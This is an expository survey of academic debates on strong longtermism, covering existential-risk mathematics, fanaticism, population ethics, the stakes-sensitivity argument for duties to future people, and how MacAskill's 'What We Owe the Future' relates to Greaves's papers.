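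His critics answer that longtermists don't need to be confident in it. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* points out that his conclusion requires an extremely low credence in risk ever falling to nearly zero. In the example above, even a 10% credence that the danger ends with this century makes the reduction worth about two centuries. *Extinction risk and longtermism* adds that a constant risk could be far lower than the 0.1% a year that the economist Nicholas Stern assumed. This reply is stronger than one that relies on the least likely possibilities in Tarsney's models, because a 10% credence isn't a tiny probability.

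Thorstad's model weakens the astronomical figures more than it weakens ASL itself. Suppose there are 10 billion people per century and a constant 20% risk. Surviving this century then secures 50 billion lives in expectation, and Greaves and MacAskill's 0.001-percentage-point reduction for $1 billion would save 0.05 lives per $100. That is twice the bednet figure, rather than 4,000 times it. However, anyone who puts the total risk at 20% probably thinks the AI risk is well above 0.1%. If it is 10%, preventing 1% of AI catastrophes saves 5 lives per $100, or 200 times the bednet figure.

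### Fanaticism

Suppose someone can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves 1,000 times as many lives in expectation, but will almost certainly save nobody. If it's permissible to save the 1,000, expected value may be the wrong guide when probabilities are tiny. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour turns this problem into an objection to longtermism by imagining a mugger who uses research on existential risk to exploit someone who maximises expected utility.

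Greaves and MacAskill take their main answer from an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, a philosopher at the Global Priorities Institute. The argument starts with a guaranteed benefit and changes it in small steps. Each step slightly lowers the chance of winning, say by 1%, and makes the prize much larger, say ten times as large, so each step looks like an improvement. After about 2,750 steps, the chance of winning is one in a trillion. If every step is an improvement and "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), the last gamble is better than the guaranteed benefit.

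Anyone who wants to avoid fanaticism and keep transitivity must therefore reject some step, where no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a tiny drop in probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this "timidity". They show that it leads to extreme risk aversion in some cases, and makes the ranking of our options depend on parts of the world our choice can't affect.

Hayden Wilkinson went further in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), arguing that we should accept fanaticism because the alternatives are worse. Someone who rejects it may have to rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently, and may also have to accept a ranking she knows she would reject if she learned more. These arguments show that rejecting fanaticism has drawbacks, but they don't make the original gamble look any more attractive. A reader who can accept neither fanaticism nor its rejection could give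 up transitivity.

Greaves and MacAskill also doubt that their case needs such extreme probabilities. They estimate that $1 billion of AI spending has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting catastrophe. People sensibly take precautions against smaller risks. For example, they wear a helmet on a 35-mile cycle ride, where the risk of death is about one in a million. But a donor who gives $10,000 of that billion reduces the risk of catastrophe by only one in 10 billion. Greaves and MacAskill admit that the case is less clear for individuals, and conclude only tentatively that fanaticism does not undermine strong longtermism.

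### Population ethics

The extinction examples also depend on whether it's bad if future people never exist. On a "person-affecting" view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. Extinction prevents future people from being born but doesn't make any of them worse off, so the lost future may not count as a loss. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the AI examples avoid this problem. If a hostile AI or a dictator took over, there could still be a huge population, and the question would be how well those people live. This reply seems right for many person-affecting views, but on those views the argument can no longer use the asteroid and pandemic cases and has to rely on the AI examples, which are the hardest to measure.

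It is also unclear how a person-affecting view should treat risk. Reducing the chance of extinction gives countless possible people a slightly higher chance of existing, some with good lives and some with bad ones, but doesn't create any particular person for certain. Thomas addresses this in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, a 2019 working paper. The asymmetry is the view that we ought to avoid creating bad lives but have no duty to create good ones. Thomas proposes principles that reduce choices under uncertainty to choices without it, builds several complete theories of the asymmetry, and asks what these theories imply about extinction and the long-run future.

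Greaves and MacAskill cited this work in 2021 for the possible ways of extending person-affecting views to risk. They had also cited Thomas in 2019, when they noted that such views might even count extinction as good. So while Tarsney and Thorstad tested a thesis that Greaves had helped to formulate, Thomas also influenced Greaves. PhilPapers also lists a 2020 paper by Tarsney and Thomas on theories that don't simply add up welfare, such as those that rank outcomes by average welfare. They found that many of these theories behave much like additive ones when our choices leave a large enough population unaffected.

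The assumption that welfare matters equally whenever it occurs is much harder to give up. Greaves and MacAskill say their argument fails if we discount future welfare merely because it is in the future, even at a modest rate. At 1% a year, welfare after the first century makes up only about 37% of the discounted total in an endless, unchanging future.

### Minimal and expansive longtermism

It is unclear how much the standard argument for longtermism establishes, even if all its premises are true. Greaves and Tarsney find that it then directly supports only "minimal" longtermism, the claim that philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers should direct significantly more resources to reducing existential risks from technology for the sake of the far future.

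"Expansive" longtermism goes further, holding that there are many ways to improve the far future, that far-future effects dominate nearly every decision, and that this would remain true even if more than half of world GDP already went to improving it. Greaves and Tarsney consider the arguments for this view much more speculative.

They also think that settling space and investing money for later altruists to spend are fairly promising ways to improve the far future. They are unconvinced by the case for faster economic growth, because growth on Earth will probably level off, and reaching that level sooner brings only a limited gain.

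Thorstad had already argued in a 2021 working paper that longtermism applies to a narrow range of decisions, because few options have long-run benefits large enough to swamp near-term ones. Longtermism could then hold for a philanthropist who is free to fund anything, but fail for someone choosing within a single cause area. Greaves and Tarsney consider a "many levers" argument that the range is wider. A nutritious breakfast might make you slightly more productive, which slightly affects economic growth, which might affect the long-run future. If the stakes are astronomical, even this effect could matter more than how the breakfast tastes. They find the argument suggestive but inconclusive, because nobody knows whether existential risk work does more good than bednets by a factor of 100 or by more than 10 billion.

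The same uncertainty affects how much to spend. Greaves and Tarsney suppose that the world spends 0.001% of GDP on existential risk, and that doubling the spending halves the good done by an additional dollar. The best level of spending is then about 0.25% of GDP if a dollar for this work now does 10 times as much good as a dollar for someone living on $500 a year, and about 71% if it does 10,000 times as much.

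Greaves and Tarsney also question whether "longtermism" is a helpful label. If reducing technological risks is the only good way to improve the far future, saying that those risks matter most would be just as true and more informative. The broader label might also lead funders to overrate hopeless projects by grouping them with valuable ones. Greaves and Tarsney leave open whether expansive longtermism is true, and often lean in different directions on the arguments for it.

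## Does strong longtermism tell us what we ought to do, and which version did "What We Owe the Future" adopt?

Even minimal longtermism says what some people should do, and a claim about value can't establish that by itself. Funding AI safety might be the best thing a philanthropist could do without being her duty. Greaves and MacAskill try to close this gap with deontic strong longtermism (DSL), which covers the same important decisions as ASL:

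- (i) We ought to choose an option that is close to the best for the far future.
- (ii) We ought to choose an option that does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

Like ASL, DSL is ex ante, so someone who chooses sensibly and is unlucky has done nothing wrong.

### The stakes-sensitivity argument

A consequentialist can move directly from ASL to DSL, because she thinks we ought to do what is best. Most other moral theories include side-constraints, which forbid some acts even when the results would be good, and personal prerogatives, which let us give our own interests extra weight. Greaves and MacAskill allow for both, and offer a "stakes-sensitivity argument" that doesn't assume consequentialism:

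- P1: If a great deal of value is at stake, no serious side-constraint applies and any personal prerogatives are comparatively minor, we ought to choose a near-best option.
- P2: The most important decisions we face today meet all these conditions.
- C: In those decisions, we ought to choose a near-best option.

According to ASL, a near-best option is also near-best for the far future and does most of its good there, so DSL follows.

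Greaves and colleagues illustrate the principle with a child beside a shallow pond. You may refuse if she asks you to wade in for her football, even if her joy would outweigh the damage to your clothes. But you must wade in if she is drowning, because much more is at stake and you would still lose little. They think longtermist work is like the drowning case. The philosopher Peter Singer introduced the drowning child in 1972, and Greaves and MacAskill describe P1 as very similar to Singer's principle.

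P1 is fairly modest. Someone can accept it and still believe that torture is always wrong, or that a parent may always save her own child. But it conflicts with Kant's notorious view that we may not lie even to save a friend's life. Greaves and MacAskill point out that in wartime people may have to give up luxuries, life with their families and even their own safety.

They use similar reasoning to deny that DSL would justify atrocities. They argue that even if the French Revolution helped make the world more liberal and democratic, this wouldn't justify the guillotine, because constraints against such serious wrongs are plausibly absolute or nearly so. They add that there is almost always another way to achieve similar long-term good, and that France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror. In the exceptions, only the constraint would rule out the atrocity. If that constraint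 is only nearly absolute, a critic can reasonably ask whether 10<sup>24</sup> future people would be enough to override it.

P2 is most plausible when someone is choosing a career, or choosing where to give an amount they have already settled on. Moving a donation from bednets to pandemic preparedness costs the donor nothing extra. P2 is less plausible when the question is how much to give, because DSL might then require us to spend most of our resources on the far future. Greaves and MacAskill reply that even if there is a limit to the sacrifice morality can require, society and most people in rich countries are nowhere near it. That seems right, but it shows only that we ought to do much more for the far future. This is weaker than DSL, because the near-best budget could still exceed the limit.

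### Duties to people who may never exist

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and MacAskill relied on a simpler principle, that constraints and prerogatives tend to become insignificant when enough value is at stake. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, calls this the Stakes Principle and rejects it. He uses a well-known example in which Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, receiving painful electric shocks, and we can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match. Many people think we should free him no matter how many viewers are watching.

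A defender of the principle could say that freeing Jones is also the better outcome. Mogensen replies that it would be better to spare a larger group slightly milder pain than to spare Jones, better still to spare an even larger group something milder, and so on down to a missed football match. If "better than" is transitive, it is better to spare enough viewers a missed match than to free Jones.

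The same steps don't show that we *ought* to leave him there, because "ought to do this rather than that" isn't always transitive. Suppose a train is about to kill five people:

- You ought to divert it towards one person, whom it will kill, rather than let it kill the five.
- You ought to let it kill the five rather than push that one person into its path, which would stop the train but leave her with terrible injuries.
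- But it is false that you ought to divert the train and kill her rather than push her, since she would be better off injured than dead.

P1 is more careful than the 2019 principle, but the Jones case seems to be a problem for it too. Leaving the match on would require no sacrifice from us and violate no ordinary side-constraint, so P1 appears to imply that we should leave him there.

Mogensen thinks the central issue for longtermism is the non-identity problem. Our choices affect who is conceived, so the people in a better future won't be the same people who would have lived in a worse one. His example is Hiroko, who can conceive now and have a blind child, or wait a year and have a different child who can see. Assuming that blindness makes a life go less well, Mogensen agrees that it would be better for Hiroko to wait, but doubts that she has to.

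She would be allowed to have the blind child if her only alternative were having no child, and she would also be allowed to have no child rather than a sighted one. Mogensen therefore asks why she isn't allowed to have the blind child rather than the sighted one. The fact that having the sighted child makes the outcome better isn't enough to explain this, because having a happy child is plausibly better than having none, and nobody is obliged to have one.

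Far more is at stake in the long-run future than in one pregnancy. Mogensen replies that if Hiroko may conceive now, she may presumably do so every time she faces the same choice, and enough repetitions would make the difference in value as large as we like. This step is open to doubt, because someone may be free to refuse any particular request for charity without being free to refuse every request for the rest of her life.

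Mogensen explains how so much value could fail to create a duty by distinguishing a reason's power to justify an act from its power to require one. The chance to save a life at great personal risk justifies breaking a promise to meet a friend for lunch, but it doesn't require you to give up an afternoon of video games. The promise does require you to give up the games. Mogensen suggests that the value of an additional happy life can justify creating it but can never require us to. He accepts that we can have a duty to prevent lives full of suffering. On this view, ASL could be true and DSL false.

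Greaves and MacAskill reply that this line of thought risks proving too much. Most of the expected damage from climate change will affect people who aren't born yet, and any policy to limit it will change who those people are. If their welfare can't create duties, it gives governments no duty to act on climate change. The reply is strong because most lives in a warmer world would still be worth living, so Mogensen's exception wouldn't cover them. It isn't decisive, since governments may have other reasons to cut emissions, such as protecting children who are already alive. The exception could also restore part of DSL, because a permanent dictatorship might make people's lives so bad that we would have a duty to prevent it.

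### Adding up small benefits

Longtermists care about the number of future people because they add up the benefits to all of them. Some moral theories restrict such addition. On a partially aggregative view, preventing severe disability in ten people can outweigh preventing one death, but preventing headaches cannot, however many people are spared. Heikkinen (2022) argues in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views* that such views conflict with strong longtermism.

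In one example, Sarah has $1 million to donate. She can give it to GiveDirectly to help about a thousand very poor households, or to an institute doing fundamental research on AI, which has a tiny chance of greatly improving an enormous number of future lives. Each future person gains a minute chance of a benefit, so each has a much weaker claim on Sarah than a family that is certain to receive cash.

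This assumes that we should judge people's claims by their prospects at the time of the decision. Heikkinen supports the assumption with a choice between two vaccines for a million children, who will all die without one. The first leaves every child with a 1% risk of death. The second saves everyone except 10,000 identified children, whom it will certainly kill. We should expect 10,000 deaths either way, but the first vaccine seems clearly better because it gives every child a good prospect of surviving.

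Greaves and MacAskill reply that people can have a duty to act even when the act would benefit each person only slightly. Fighting for Britain in the Second World War, or voting in an election, makes very little expected difference to any other individual. In at least some such cases, they say, a person clearly has a duty to act.

Heikkinen answers that a partially aggregative view can accept this, because it ignores small benefits only when they compete with much larger ones. On such a view, you may have to vote, but not if voting means leaving someone to die. Greaves and MacAskill concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up the chance to save many identified people, and that this difference may matter. Their reply therefore works against views that always ignore small benefits, but not against the more plausible partially aggregative ones.

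Heikkinen accepts that identified people can't have absolute priority. As Mogensen points out, it would be absurd to save one identified patient instead of vaccinating billions of people against a deadly disease. Heikkinen therefore assumes that the AI donation's expected value is higher, but not overwhelmingly so. Greaves and MacAskill's estimates put AI work overwhelmingly ahead of bednets, so Heikkinen's objection is much stronger if those estimates are far too high.

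Emma Curran has also worked on this problem, and PhilPapers cites her on whether longtermism holds under partial aggregation. Charlotte Unruh challenges DSL more directly by denying that we have a duty to make the future go best. Someone who agrees with her can still accept ASL and narrower duties, such as a duty not to harm future people.

### "A" priority or "the" priority

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), written for a general audience, argues that improving the long-term future should be *a* key moral priority, one among several, and does not defend strong longtermism. Reich and Manuali, in *The Long, Long, Long Run*, quote an appendix in which MacAskill distinguishes this claim from the view that improving the long-term future is *the* priority. In the *End Notes* to *What We Owe the Future*, he says he isn't defending a version of longtermism on which our obligation to help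 future people overrides all other reasons. "Priority" could refer to value or to duty, so the stronger claim in the appendix doesn't correspond exactly to either ASL or DSL.

MacAskill explained his choice in a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he co-founded. He said the difference between the weaker and stronger claims has little practical importance now. He guessed that society spends perhaps 0.1% of its resources on safeguarding the future, and said he would be very happy if that rose to 1%. He didn't know whether the longtermist case for spending more would stop holding at 1%, 10% or 50%. He was also much more confident in the weaker claim, and less happy to defend the stronger one in public because it is more controversial.

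The practical argument is reasonable for governments, which could spend far more on the future before the two claims had different practical implications. It is less helpful to a donor who must choose between bednets and AI safety, because knowing that both are priorities doesn't settle which one to fund.

Reich and Manuali, who work on political theory at Stanford, conclude that MacAskill chose the weaker claim for branding reasons. They cite his earlier decision to reserve the plain word "longtermism" for the weaker view. He clearly cared about public appeal, but he could also have been unsure of the stronger claim. The charge that he hid that claim is only partly fair, since he states it in the book, though in an appendix that many readers probably skip.

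MacAskill has not renounced the stronger view. Bykvist notes in a review, also titled *What We Owe The Future*, that MacAskill thinks there is a strong case for it. MacAskill and Greaves still defend it in the 2025 version of their paper.

### What the book shares with Greaves's papers

The book and the 2021 paper both compare humanity to an imprudent teenager whose choices now will affect the rest of her life. The book adds that a teenager knows roughly how long she will live, but humanity doesn't. The shared image doesn't show that MacAskill took it from Greaves, because they wrote the paper together and it cites an unpublished manuscript of his when it introduces longtermism.

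Greaves and colleagues explain persistent states with the image of a golf ball that the wind blows around a putting green until it drops into a hole. In "What We Owe the Future", MacAskill similarly compares civilisation to a giant ball that is rolling over rugged ground and will eventually slow down and settle in a valley. He adds a claim about timing, arguing that today's rapid economic and technological change can't continue for more than a few thousand years, so we live in an unusually good period for influencing where the ball stops.

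The book applies this idea to moral values, which could become permanent through "value lock-in", for example if an AI system took control. In *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, Stein describes the book's advice as keeping the glass molten, so that later generations can improve on our values.

The book measures long-run changes with a framework that MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder set out in a GPI technical report, *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (2022). Significance is the average value a state of affairs adds per unit of time, persistence is how long it lasts, and contingency is how much of that duration depends on a particular decision or event. The framework multiplies the three together. Suppose a reform adds 10 units of value a year for 1,000 years, but without today's campaigners it would have started 100 years later and ended at the same time. Only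 a tenth of its duration is due to them, so they added 1,000 units of value, not 10,000.

Persistence is closely related to the persistent states in Greaves and MacAskill's paper. Contingency adds a useful test, because causing even a permanent change achieves nothing extra if it would have happened just as soon anyway. Greaves did not co-write the framework, though Thomas, who did, was her colleague.

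The book's first chapter shows little sign of Greaves's direct influence. Its end notes cite Derek Parfit, Toby Ord and Mogensen, among others, but not her. When MacAskill described to 80,000 Hours how he came to accept longtermism, he said that Ord had introduced him to existential risk in 2009 and that he had thought the idea "crackpot". He credited Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Carl Shulman as early thinkers, and said the philosophical arguments had become more robust over time. Greaves did some of that later work, but he didn't name her in this account.

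The book also treats cluelessness more practically than Greaves does. According to Plant's *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future* (2023), MacAskill admits that we are often deeply uncertain about the future, and compares longtermism to an expedition into unknown territory. He recommends preparing in ways that seem broadly useful, such as avoiding wars, and doing more research where the right priorities are unclear. This advice is sensible if we can tell which actions are broadly useful. Complex cluelessness puts that judgement in doubt, because there may be substantial reasons to expect even these actions to do harm. In the interview, MacAskill said he was most troubled by the objection that people a century from now might find we had missed something crucial.

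### How much the weaker claim asks of us

MacAskill places firm limits on what we must do for the future. Bykvist reports that the book lets us favour ourselves and the people close to us, and says we should never violate rights for the greater good. It also says we are never required to ensure that more happy people come into existence, though MacAskill argues that it is a loss if they don't. This position is very close to Mogensen's view that a happy life makes the world better but nobody has a duty to create it.

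Bykvist doubts that these limits will hold. When we are unsure which moral principle is right, MacAskill recommends a compromise that weighs each principle by how likely it is to be true and how much is at stake if it is. There could be so many future people that the principle of maximising expected value could determine the compromise almost every time, even for someone who thinks the principle is probably false. This would bring back something like DSL without the stakes-sensitivity argument.

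If the limits hold, it's unclear how much the book's view requires of us. MacAskill says we should do much more for future generations than we do now, and Greaves and MacAskill's reply about demandingness supports the same conclusion. Bykvist asks how much more we could do before conflicting with ordinary morality. He also doubts that the basic claim is revolutionary, since Sweden's constitution already directs public institutions to promote a good environment for future generations. His overall opinion of the book is still positive.

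Plant objects that MacAskill never defines "key priority" and that his three premises don't establish one. The premises are that future people count, that there could be many of them, and that we can make their lives better. All three are also true of philosophers, but it doesn't follow that helping philosophers is a key moral priority. The argument needs a comparison with other causes, which Greaves and MacAskill's cost-effectiveness estimates were meant to provide.

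Plant also uses the book's own framework to criticize its main historical example, the abolition of slavery. MacAskill thinks abolition might never have happened without the early abolitionists. Plant finds this hard to believe, because many people often reach the same moral ideas at around the same time. Even if the abolitionists ended slavery 300 years early, he says, that would be a magnificent achievement but not an effect lasting a million years. This is a fair criticism of the example, but it matters less for extinction, which would be permanent whether or not anyone had influenced the distant future before.

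The weaker claim has nevertheless entered academic philosophy. In *Longtermist political philosophy*, Barrett and Schmidt cite MacAskill's book for their definition of longtermism and label the two claims "weak" and "strong".
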